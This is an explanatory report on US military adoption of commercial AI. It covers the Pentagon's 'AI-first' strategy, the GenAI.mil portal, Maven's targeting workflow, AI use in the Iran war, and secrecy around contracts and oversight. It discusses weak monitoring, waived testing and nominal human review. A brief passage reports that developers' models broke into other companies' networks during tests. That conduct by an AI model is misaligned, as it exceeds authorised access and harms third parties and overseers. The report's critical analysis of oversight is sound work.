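# Military adoption of AI through agreements with technology firms: safety, oversight and dependence on suppliers

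## What does it mean for a military to be "AI-first"?

Armed forces now get much of their most capable artificial intelligence through contracts with the technology firms that also sell it to businesses and the public. The fullest public record of this comes from the United States. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight firms to run their AI on its classified networks. The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, presents them as a step toward "an AI-first fighting force".

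Among the eight, OpenAI and Google develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. SpaceX's AI business makes the Grok models, and Reflection is a younger developer. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle run large clouds, and NVIDIA designs chips. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the press release that morning listed only seven companies, and Oracle joined later the same day. A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some companies were already on contract while others were still finalising details, so the announcement was partly a statement of intent.

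### The January 2026 strategy

In December 2025 the Pentagon promised an "AI-first" workforce. In a six-page strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026, its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered every part of the organisation to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum comes close to defining the term. Staffs must ask how they would have designed a procedure, a tactic or a whole concept of operations if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it that way rather than just add AI to existing work. For example, a supply office would ask whether anyone needs its weekly stock report once software can read the stock records directly, instead of just having a chatbot draft the report.

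The Pentagon uses funding decisions to promote the use of AI. Its cost office reviews the resources of military exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI, and figures on usage and mission impact are to be the main basis for deciding which AI projects get more funding.

Seven lead projects, which Hegseth calls "Pace-Setting Projects", are meant to show the new tempo. Each has a single accountable leader, and the department's leadership gets monthly updates on its progress.

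- **Swarm Forge** brings elite combat units together with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps toward a goal instead of answering one question. Their field is battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it.
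- **Ender's Foundry** builds simulations.
- **Open Arsenal** is to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** concerns deterrence, and its one-line description (a move from static postures to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results") leaves its content obscure.
- **GenAI.mil** is a portal that gives all staff access to commercial models.
- **Enterprise Agents** applies AI agents to office work.

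Most of the other orders have dates attached. Counted from 9 January, they fall due as follows.

| Time allowed | Due | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8 February 2026 | Each service, combatant command and agency picks at least three projects of its own to follow the seven, and components hand over catalogues of their data |
| 90 days | 9 April 2026 | The Pentagon's AI office sets benchmarks for "model objectivity", to serve as a main criterion in buying models |
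| 180 days | 8 July 2026 | Standard "any lawful use" language goes into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services |
| Six months | 9 July 2026 | Each lead project gives a first demonstration with the people who will use it |
| 30 days, standing rule | From each public release | The newest models reach military users |
| 7 days, standing rule | From each refusal | An office that denies the AI office data must justify itself to a senior official |

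In the standing rule on new models, headed "AI Model Parity", Hegseth wrote that the department cannot work with models "that are months or years old", and he made delivery within 30 days a primary criterion for future purchases. A supplier with a good model is therefore at a disadvantage if it is slow to get that model onto military networks.

The order on contract language concerns who sets the limits on how the military uses AI. AI firms usually sell their models with a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with them. Hegseth wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". An "all lawful uses" clause in a contract removes the supplier's own limits, leaving only those set by law.

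Hegseth also lists as "blockers" the rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring, and the authorisations that software needs before it may run on a military network, as well as testing, evaluation and certification. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not statutory, including the Pentagon's own rules on testing. His reason, given in the memorandum, is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. In AI research the word means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend, and if he meant that, he was accepting some misbehaviour in exchange for speed.

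The official wording has since changed. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office that runs most of this programme, from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to the Super Intelligence Office, and gave it the mission of an "SI-First" military. An executive order had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, the new term covers the same technologies, and the rules on security, purchasing and responsible use have not changed. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that outside experts want the office to publish the kind of information it used to supply.

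### Four kinds of military AI

The term "AI-first" covers products that have little in common beyond the technology, and much of the public argument is mistaken because people treat them as one thing.

AI office assistants write, summarise and search. One example is ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version of OpenAI's chatbot. In its launch notice, the Department of War says the tool is for "document-heavy unclassified work" and mentions planning, policy, logistics and administration. Filling in travel forms is a typical job.

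A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends, and a person makes the decision. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the CDAO describes as a platform that combines sensor data and detects objects in it in real time.

AI agents that act on networks make changes to live computer systems as well as giving advice. In October 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, described teams of agents that help run, defend and attack networks. Humans check all of the agents' work for now, he said, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, but his command decides week by week which tasks the agents may do alone and intends to give them more freedom as they prove themselves.

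An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Of the seven lead projects, Swarm Forge comes closest to this, though a drone swarm does not have to choose its own targets.

The agreements with frontier developers mainly concern office assistants and decision support. In May the Pentagon gave their purposes as streamlining "data synthesis", improving "situational understanding" and augmenting "warfighter decision-making", all of which involve helping a person decide. The announcement neither mentions autonomous weapons nor excludes them, since "lawful operational use" is a broad phrase. The boundaries between these uses also move. In a CDAO timeline, the Agent Network project, which began with the US command for the Indo-Pacific, fields its first "targeting agents" within a year. An agent that draws up a list of targets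 is decision support as long as an officer examines the list. If the officer approves every list without examining it, the agent is still called decision support, but the officer has a smaller part in the decision.

### Layers of supply and classified networks

A model reaches a soldier through several layers of supply. The bottom layer is the chips that do the calculation. The next is the cloud, meaning data centres and the software that rents out their computing power. The model runs on the cloud, and an integrator such as Palantir builds models and military data into one working system for the military user. Integration is a large business. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services a task order worth $821 million for core integration work on its War Data Platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

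Some firms supply more than one layer. When the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini for its portal, it got both the model and the cloud it runs on from one company, as Google Cloud (2025) advertised. NVIDIA sells chips and also backs Reflection, which makes models. The eight firms in the announcement therefore cannot all replace one another. If OpenAI's model fails at some task, for example, Oracle's data centres cannot take its place.

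The layers must be inside a network that the Pentagon has approved for the data involved. A classified network is one that the government approves for secret data and keeps separate from the public internet. Its users can't open the public ChatGPT website, so the supplier and customer must install an approved version inside the network. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The May agreements concern Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified data.

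Progress there is hard to see from outside. In September 2026, almost five months after the announcement, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, still spoke of this as a future step. He said that the department was "going to proliferate" frontier models on its secret network, its top secret network and the special access programmes, which have even tighter rules (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

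### GenAI.mil

Far more is public about GenAI.mil, the general AI portal for the Pentagon's roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It operates at Level 5, so it holds no classified material. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one model, Gemini for Government. A pop-up on staff computers read "I want YOU to use AI", and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Hegseth wrote in a message to the workforce that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day", as quoted by Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

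Officials said at the launch that ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's Claude would follow soon. OpenAI announced its part on 9 February 2026, and in June one of its officials still expected to be live in "early July", according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government both arrived on 31 August. Claude was not added, because the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the terms of use. A portal meant to offer a choice of models therefore ran on one for almost nine months. ChatGPT took more than 200 days from announcement to launch, which suggests how ambitious the 30-day rule is, although a first installation is harder than an update.

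Officials say about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the GenAI.mil portal opened. The number of people who had used the portal passed one million in February, 1.3 million by May and 1.6 million in June. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* puts it at 1.7 million by the end of August. These totals are cumulative, so someone who logged in once in December counts the same as someone who uses the portal every day.

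Officials contradict one another on how many people use AI regularly. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke in June of a million and a half people "using AI every day". In September Mazol put near-daily users at about half a million, roughly one in six of the workforce. A day later Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, claimed up to two million users a week, more than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever tried the portal. Mazol's figure is probably the best, since only he separated regular users from others. None of these figures measures whether the work improved, which matters more here than it would for an ordinary office tool because Hegseth made usage one of the measures that decide funding.

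Stanley has also warned that computing power is running short. He wants models of the "right size" for each job to hold down running costs, which is hard to reconcile with an order to field the newest model every time.

### The argument over speed

Officials give three reasons for adopting AI quickly. The first is competition with China. Stanley argued in September that holding back while Beijing presses ahead would be "unilateral disarmament", and that the American lead lies in commercial firms whose work the military has to put to use (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* carries the speech). The second is the volume of data, which no staff could read unaided. The Defense Logistics Agency alone handles roughly 13 billion transactions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. The third is staff time. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI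 Task Force, says that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and that another cut a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick was describing his own team's tools, and two tasks don't show how much time AI would save across the department. But a force that waits for a flawless system keeps using the old one, which is slower and also makes mistakes.

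The main worry is that the military will field models faster than it can test them. Thirty days is a short time to learn how a new model behaves on military work, and Hegseth counts testing among the blockers. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for programme managers by Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, discusses the 30-day rule alongside duties in the defence authorisation act for 2026. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive those duties because they are law, so the managers have to satisfy both. Some of the dangers would not show up in a test of the model alone. Garrett Lee of the software firm Broadcom gave a hypothetical case, reported in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A logistics office gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply records, readiness data and deployment information, each properly protected. Someone asks which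 units are most likely to be in trouble over the next 60 days, and the system produces an assessment of the force's weak points that no document in the office contained.

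## What do armed forces use these systems for?

Office work is the leading use by number of users. GenAI.mil has drawn many times more people than the Maven Smart System, the main American platform for finding and striking targets. Maven has more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon planned for both kinds of use. In 2024 its Task Force Lima reviewed hundreds of tasks that generative AI might help with and sorted them into 15 areas, according to Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests $1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions*. These areas include combat functions such as targeting, intelligence and cyber operations, as well as functions common to any large organisation, such as finance, personnel, healthcare and purchasing.

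Targeting gets most of the press coverage. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, argues that the spread of AI throughout defence organisations deserves more attention, because people who use a tool for everything come to treat it as normal and may think less carefully in order to work faster.

### Office work and supply

Service members use generative AI to write personnel evaluations, award citations and counselling statements, which record discussions with subordinates about their performance or conduct. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) takes these examples from Small Wars Journal, a military magazine. It also describes officials using AI to draft reports that Congress requires.

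Users differ on how much the portal helps. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes two officials with access to it, who spoke anonymously at a conference in September. One uses it "for anything I can" and refuses to look at work that the team has not run through AI at least once, partly to make people learn the skill. The other, who pays for Claude at home, warned against overselling and claimed to do in 20 minutes with Claude what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil has no API, the connection through which other programs can send requests to a model. The official could not build agents with it or use it inside an email inbox, and so has to copy text in and out by hand.

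Other users could evidently build agents. In July the GenAI.mil task force taught Pacific Fleet sailors to build them, and the agents that Captain Hetrick credits with saving a lot of time came from work with an Army division. Access may have differed between units, or the official may not have known about the feature.

In October Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered a trial of AI for a more consequential office task, deciding how secret a piece of information is. The Air Force developed the system, known as ACME, and the trial is to begin on a small scale within six months (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If it succeeds, ACME will become the single reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. The Pentagon has a paper backlog of about 140 million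 pages, and according to an official notice in August, the present methods lead to high error rates and frequent over-classification. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought automation could reduce such mistakes, but warned that it could also make new ones faster and that an adversary might work out a secret from many individually harmless releases.

Maven began as a tool for watching drone video, but the Pentagon now uses it for logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). One reason was the war with Iran, which Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said had shown that planners needed a better way to plan operations around a 90-day picture of their munitions stocks.

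### How the Maven Smart System works

Project Maven began in 2017, when the military was collecting far more video than its analysts could watch. The satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a day of its images. Image recognition was supposed to search the material first.

Special operators in Somalia at first found Project Maven's software useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare, which draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. With a contractor's help they later found some uses for it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of the software's detections were wrong. Google, the original technology partner, left in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took over.

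*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the fullest public account of the present system. The following sequence draws on that paper, Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) and press reports.

1. Sensor data comes in. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 sources in 2024 and uses more now.
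2. Image recognition marks objects. Computer-vision models search the video and the images, and a yellow box appears on the screen around each possible target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
3. The software fuses the sources. It puts everything on one map, so that an analyst can compare a vehicle in a yellow box with, say, a radio signal from the same spot.
4. The system proposes targets. A user can pick out a single detection or ask for a list by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and have the system rank it by importance.
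5. A person reviews the target. Officers are supposed to do this before every strike order, though how closely they look is in dispute.
6. The software suggests a weapon. It ranks the available aircraft and other strike forces by time to strike, distance and fuel, and the user can order the strike from the same screen.
7. The user assesses the result. Drones and satellites show the damage, and the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

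The Decoder, citing The Guardian, reports that when the software recommends a weapon in the sixth step, it takes account of stocks and of how each weapon performed against similar targets before. It also reportedly uses "automated reasoning" to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The Decoder does not explain how the software does that or what an officer sees of it, though both would matter a good deal to anyone who relies on the answer.

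The second step uses image recognition. The third mainly combines data from formats that weren't designed to work together, and it may have saved the most time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Language models came later, when Palantir added Anthropic's Claude under a November 2024 partnership. They let users question Maven in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the government's mapping and imagery agency, told Manson that they help analysts interpret what an adversary intends and develop courses of action. They can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image-recognition models. For instance, an analyst might ask which launchers have moved at night in the past week. The language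 model would answer from the image-recognition models' detections, so an error in those detections would carry over into its answer.

Some of the language model's uses are clerical. Users can upload documents to Maven Threads, a Palantir tool, and ask questions about them, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's data. Another function searches a library of disclosure rules to help officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies, which is normally a slow procedure.

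It is less clear which component ranks the targets. Klare and the newspapers attribute the ranking to Maven and Claude together, and CSIS mentions a separate recommendation algorithm only for choosing the weapon. The difference matters for testing because a tester can check a fixed scoring formula by working through the numbers, but a language model may answer differently when someone rewords the question.

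Maven is now a permanent part of the American military, and NATO allies use it too. In March 2026 Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing strikes.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 over the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. That averages about 340 a day, which fits the CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the third week, reported in *AI at War* (2026), an AFP story published by Newsmax. The White House called all of them legitimate military targets, though one strike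 on the first day destroyed a primary school in Minab.

Officials have publicly confirmed that AI played a part in this. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said on 11 March that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds. At a Palantir conference the next day, Stanley described how Maven combines data, finds the unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action. Officials also told Breaking Defense, for its article *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, that Maven helped to plan and coordinate the strikes, and that military users went through 20 billion tokens a day. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Even spread over 100,000 users, that is 200,000 tokens each, far more than a person types or reads in a day, so software probably passed most of the text to the models automatically.

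Accounts of what Claude did in the war rely on unnamed sources. The Washington Post, in a report available in short form as The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), cited three people familiar with Maven who said it helped find and rank targets in real time. Two of them said Claude was used daily within Maven across most parts of the military. According to The Decoder, the Post also reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets with exact coordinates. This does not establish how many of the first thousand targets came from lists that planners had drawn up before the war.

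The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude hours earlier. "Target identification" could mean picking out a building as a military site, or it could mean the much smaller contribution of summarising several reports about a building that analysts already had on a list.

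In June the Pentagon's AI chief declared under oath that the military had used Grok in the strikes, according to Iran Herald's *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, which reprints the Russian state outlet RT. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), from the Turkish agency Anadolu, attributes the same claim to a senior Pentagon official. A sworn statement by a named official is better evidence than an anonymous remark. But the government submitted it in a lawsuit over xAI's data centres in Memphis, which it wanted the court to treat as vital to national security, so it had reason to make Grok's role sound large. The statement also fits poorly with CSIS's account, in which Claude had supplied all of Maven's language-model functions up to that point. Grok may have run in some other system, or been added to Maven after CSIS wrote.

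Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies war, told Fortune (2026) in March that strikes at this pace would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. This is an informed inference from the number of targets and the time it took to hit them, but Jones had no data on what each system contributed.

### Ten projects and the autonomous drones

Maven is one of many programmes. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, an article in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, summarises what appears to be the same report and describes seven of the projects.

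| Who runs it | What the AI is for | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Sensors on the XM30, a future infantry fighting vehicle, that detect and track enemy drones | Planned |
| Navy | Automatic target recognition on unmanned vessels | Entering use |
| Special Operations Command | CHAOS, a system that lets air and sea drones from different makers operate together autonomously | In development |
| Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University | AI agents that bring data from several sources together behind one language model | In development |
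| Marine Corps | A network of agents to advise battalions and small units that are in heavy fighting and cut off from their commanders | In testing |
| Intelligence agencies | A search for military objects in satellite images and video | In use |
| Space Force | Monitoring of orbit, including telling disguised weapons from debris | Entering use |

Most of these systems help a person notice something or make a decision. CHAOS is closer to autonomy, and the Navy's vessels could fall into either group, since the same recognition software can alert a sailor or guide a weapon. Any rule that a human must check the output would be hard to apply to the Marine Corps project, because its intended users are tired, under fire and unable to ask anyone else.

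GAO questioned an official involved in each of the ten projects. Six of the officials had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said the project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and GAO selected the ten, so the same shares may not hold for the other 290 or more. The answers on monitoring matter most for judging whether the systems are useful, because a force that does not monitor a system in the field cannot tell whether it works there.

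Fully autonomous drones are also in use, according to press reports. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* cites a New York Times article of 24 August 2026 on drones guided by machine-learning software on NVIDIA chips. The Intercept mentions them in one sentence and does not say whose drones they were or what they attacked. Software that steers a drone from an onboard chip differs from the language models on GenAI.mil, and the report is not evidence that ChatGPT or Claude has controlled a weapon. In September, Hegseth announced a new Pentagon command for autonomous weapons, including drones.

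### Evidence that the tools improve results

For office work, the evidence is mostly officials' estimates. In June, Fortune (2026) reported an official claim that AI had cut the work on one report to Congress from 200 hours to five. The claim does not cover whether the report was as good as before or whether the five hours include checking it, so the real saving may be smaller. It also concerns a single report, presumably chosen because it went well. Experience in private firms gives some reason for caution. Analysts cited by Fortune found that AI saves workers up to an hour a day but that productivity has risen little or not at all, which they attribute to too few people using it.

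One comparison comes closer to measuring Maven's effect on targeting. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the cell performed as well as the one that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Maven probably accounts for some of this hundredfold saving in staff, but not all of it. The exercises had no real enemy trying to hide and deceive, and drones, communications and computing had improved over the two decades since the invasion.

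The other figures for targeting are weaker. An unnamed official at the mapping and imagery agency told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. CSIS says the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran were ten times what was possible before Maven. These figures all measure speed or volume. CSIS also says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment, but it gives no error rate to support this.

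The evidence is weakest on accuracy. The only accuracy figure cited here, that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, dates from its first years, and the software has improved since. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell AFP how Maven had performed in Iran. A useful test would give the same images to two groups of analysts, only one of which used the system, and count the targets each group missed and the civilian objects it marked as military. In a war, investigators could check a random sample of strikes to see whether each target was what the system had labelled it. The Pentagon may have done such tests in secret, but outsiders can see only that the system is fast and cannot judge its accuracy without the results.

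Claims about which model is best have the same weakness. In March, unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Claude was "vastly better for warfare" than its rivals, which might need months to come close. In September, when the Pentagon was well into replacing Claude, Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Both accounts could be true, since the models changed a lot in those six months. But Michael was defending his own department's decision, and neither he nor the insiders offered test results.

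Even if an AI system is accurate, the strikes it supports may not achieve their purpose. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victury". Maven can produce a longer list of targets in less time, but the people who ordered the war had to judge whether destroying those targets would make Iran give way.

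## What do the agreements say, and what is kept secret?

The Pentagon usually publishes little about a contract with an AI firm beyond the firm's name, a maximum value and a sentence or two on its purpose. Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from a lawsuit that The Intercept brought under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the outlet obtained more than 400 pages and reported on them in September 2026. The pages contain the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI made with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, and later amendments. The government blacked out large parts of many pages.

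### A contract form outside the normal rules

All four firms signed a prototype other transaction agreement. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this as a binding agreement that funds research and prototypes without all the regulations that apply to traditional contracts. Those regulations exist largely to prevent overcharging and favouritism. Complying with them takes time and specialised staff, which a firm that sells mostly to businesses and consumers may lack. A model can also be out of date before a slow purchase is complete. When it announced the awards, the CDAO (2025) said they proved that defence purchasing can move "at the speed of emerging technology".

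The entry for OpenAI's agreement on HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards, shows some of the requirements that this type of agreement avoids. The agreement is exempt from the government's cost accounting standards, which govern how contractors calculate the costs they charge, and OpenAI does not have to file a subcontracting plan. The entry lists the Pentagon's competition as full and open, but the number of bidders as "Not Applicable".

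The Pentagon may also skip some testing, because experiments and research projects do not always require testing or a risk assessment, according to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group. Its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues that these projects need such checks because they concern critical national security problems. An exemption makes sense for an experiment that never leaves the laboratory, but The Intercept reports that these prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks. A system could therefore reach users without the usual checks unless somebody tested it later. The Pentagon has also fast-tracked contracts for experimental drones. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested.

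Such awards are hard to find in public records. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site, omits them because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary contracts. An older database, FPDS, listed them, and anyone could search it anonymously. In late February 2026 the government began redirecting that site's visitors to SAM.gov, which shows these awards only to users who log in. When Poulson's article was written about a month later, researchers with some technical skill could still get the data through automated queries to the old database.

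The $3.5 million agreement in Poulson's title pays OpenAI for "AI platform training" at Cyber Command. HigherGov dates it to October 2025, but five months later the only human-written discussion Poulson could find was a LinkedIn post from a procurement analysis company. A search for xAI would miss one of the four 2025 awards, which HigherGov lists under "AIQ Phase LLC". The award is almost certainly xAI's, because the other three entries name their companies and the four award numbers are consecutive. The official data also contains two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI, which Ronald Lovelace, a security researcher, planted to expose a weakness in the system. He reported the problem in mid-2025, but the entries were still there the following March.

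Headlines about these contracts usually cite $200 million, which is a ceiling on what the Pentagon may spend on each one. At signing, it committed $1,999,998 to each firm, about one per cent of the ceiling. EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) reproduces the notice of Google's award, which gives both figures. By the end of March 2026, the commitment to OpenAI had risen by one dollar, although the agreement had been expanded to include classified networks. The money for that work may have come from another budget, or the record may have been out of date.

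### The four agreements of July 2025

The CDAO announced the awards together on 14 July 2025, though OpenAI's agreement had started on 16 June. It said the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows" for a variety of missions. Anthropic described its own award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes that advance national security. OpenAI's project was originally to last one year, but the Pentagon later extended it to June 2027.

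OpenAI's announcement emphasised the civilian side of its contract. As quoted in insideHPC's *OpenAI Wins $200M Contract Targeting Defense Department Efficiency* (2025), it mentioned healthcare for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchases, and "proactive cyber defense". The Pentagon's notice of the same award referred to "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Under the released contracts, all four firms are to provide prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". OpenAI's examples fit that wording, but few readers of its announcement would have guessed that the work extended to fighting.

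All four agreements cover more than the delivery of software. An information-sharing clause allows the Pentagon to give the firms test data based on military uses, briefings on its operations and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the firms provide access to their best language models, brief the Pentagon on how those models perform and how they expect the technology to develop, and comment on its AI strategy. Google is also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI, in classified and unclassified sessions, and to lead several seminars on responsible AI.

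Engineers and policy experts from all four firms take part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined situation. They might discuss what a command should do if its AI supply tool began giving wrong fuel figures during an evacuation. According to the contracts, the exchange is meant to refine the models for problems in areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

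The military and its suppliers have practical reasons to work this closely. Developers who know nothing about military work will probably build the wrong product, and officers who don't know a model's weaknesses will probably misuse it. But a firm that comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy is also advising a customer on how much to buy from the firm. If the same firm reports on what adversaries can do with AI, it has a reason to overstate the threat.

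Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the terms have engineers working "in lockstep" with the military on surveillance, targeting and killing. The quoted passages clearly support her point about close cooperation but do not mention targeting by name. "Autonomous systems" could mean weapons, but the term also covers unarmed vehicles and some software.

Later versions of the agreements add to what the firms must deliver. The government blacked out the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. During negotiations over such amendments, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for classified use.

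### Developers forecasting their own risks

The agreements also schedule "risk forecasting" exercises, in which the developers predict the dangers their future products might bring. According to the contracts, these firms have advanced forecasting methods and a clear view of the next generation of models, and so can help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". The developers do have an advantage over outside experts, who cannot test a model that its developer has not yet shown to anyone. The developer may know months in advance that the model will be much better at, for example, finding flaws in software.

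Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest in the firms' forecasts, which she says have so far had little evidence behind them and have emphasised risks that suit the firms, such as an AI arms race or a threat to human existence. A warning about an arms race is also an argument for buying more AI, but a firm has no commercial reason to predict that its next model will misread handwritten Persian. Khlaaf wants independent assessors to judge the risks, particularly where lives depend on the result.

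Khlaaf also cites recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. These incidents are good evidence that the developers cannot reliably predict what their models will do, even in tests they set up themselves. The incidents also make it seem less speculative that a model could act beyond its instructions, which is one of the risks developers warn about.

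The Pentagon could keep asking developers for forecasts and have an independent assessor check them against what the models did after release. The Intercept's account of the contracts mentions no such check, though one might exist in the redacted parts or elsewhere in the Pentagon.

### The OpenAI amendment of 27 February 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI signed an amendment that allowed the military to use its models on classified networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The amendment is the only contract for classified networks in the released papers. When The Intercept published, it was still waiting for the other firms' equivalent contracts.

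Under the amendment, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help government staff install and use the system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", which include the combatant commands that run American operations in each region. OpenAI said on its website that the engineers have security clearances and that cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". An engineer at a headquarters could both help users and watch for misuse, but the two jobs may conflict, because someone under pressure to get the system working before an operation is badly placed to tell the command to stop using it.

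The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The heading could refer to monitoring by OpenAI, the Pentagon or both. Who does the monitoring matters because a supplier may see very little of what its model does on a classified network. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike on the school in Minab.

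None of the Google and xAI papers released so far contains an oversight section, but the firms may still have agreed to oversight terms. Such terms would most likely be in their contracts for classified networks, which the government has not yet released.

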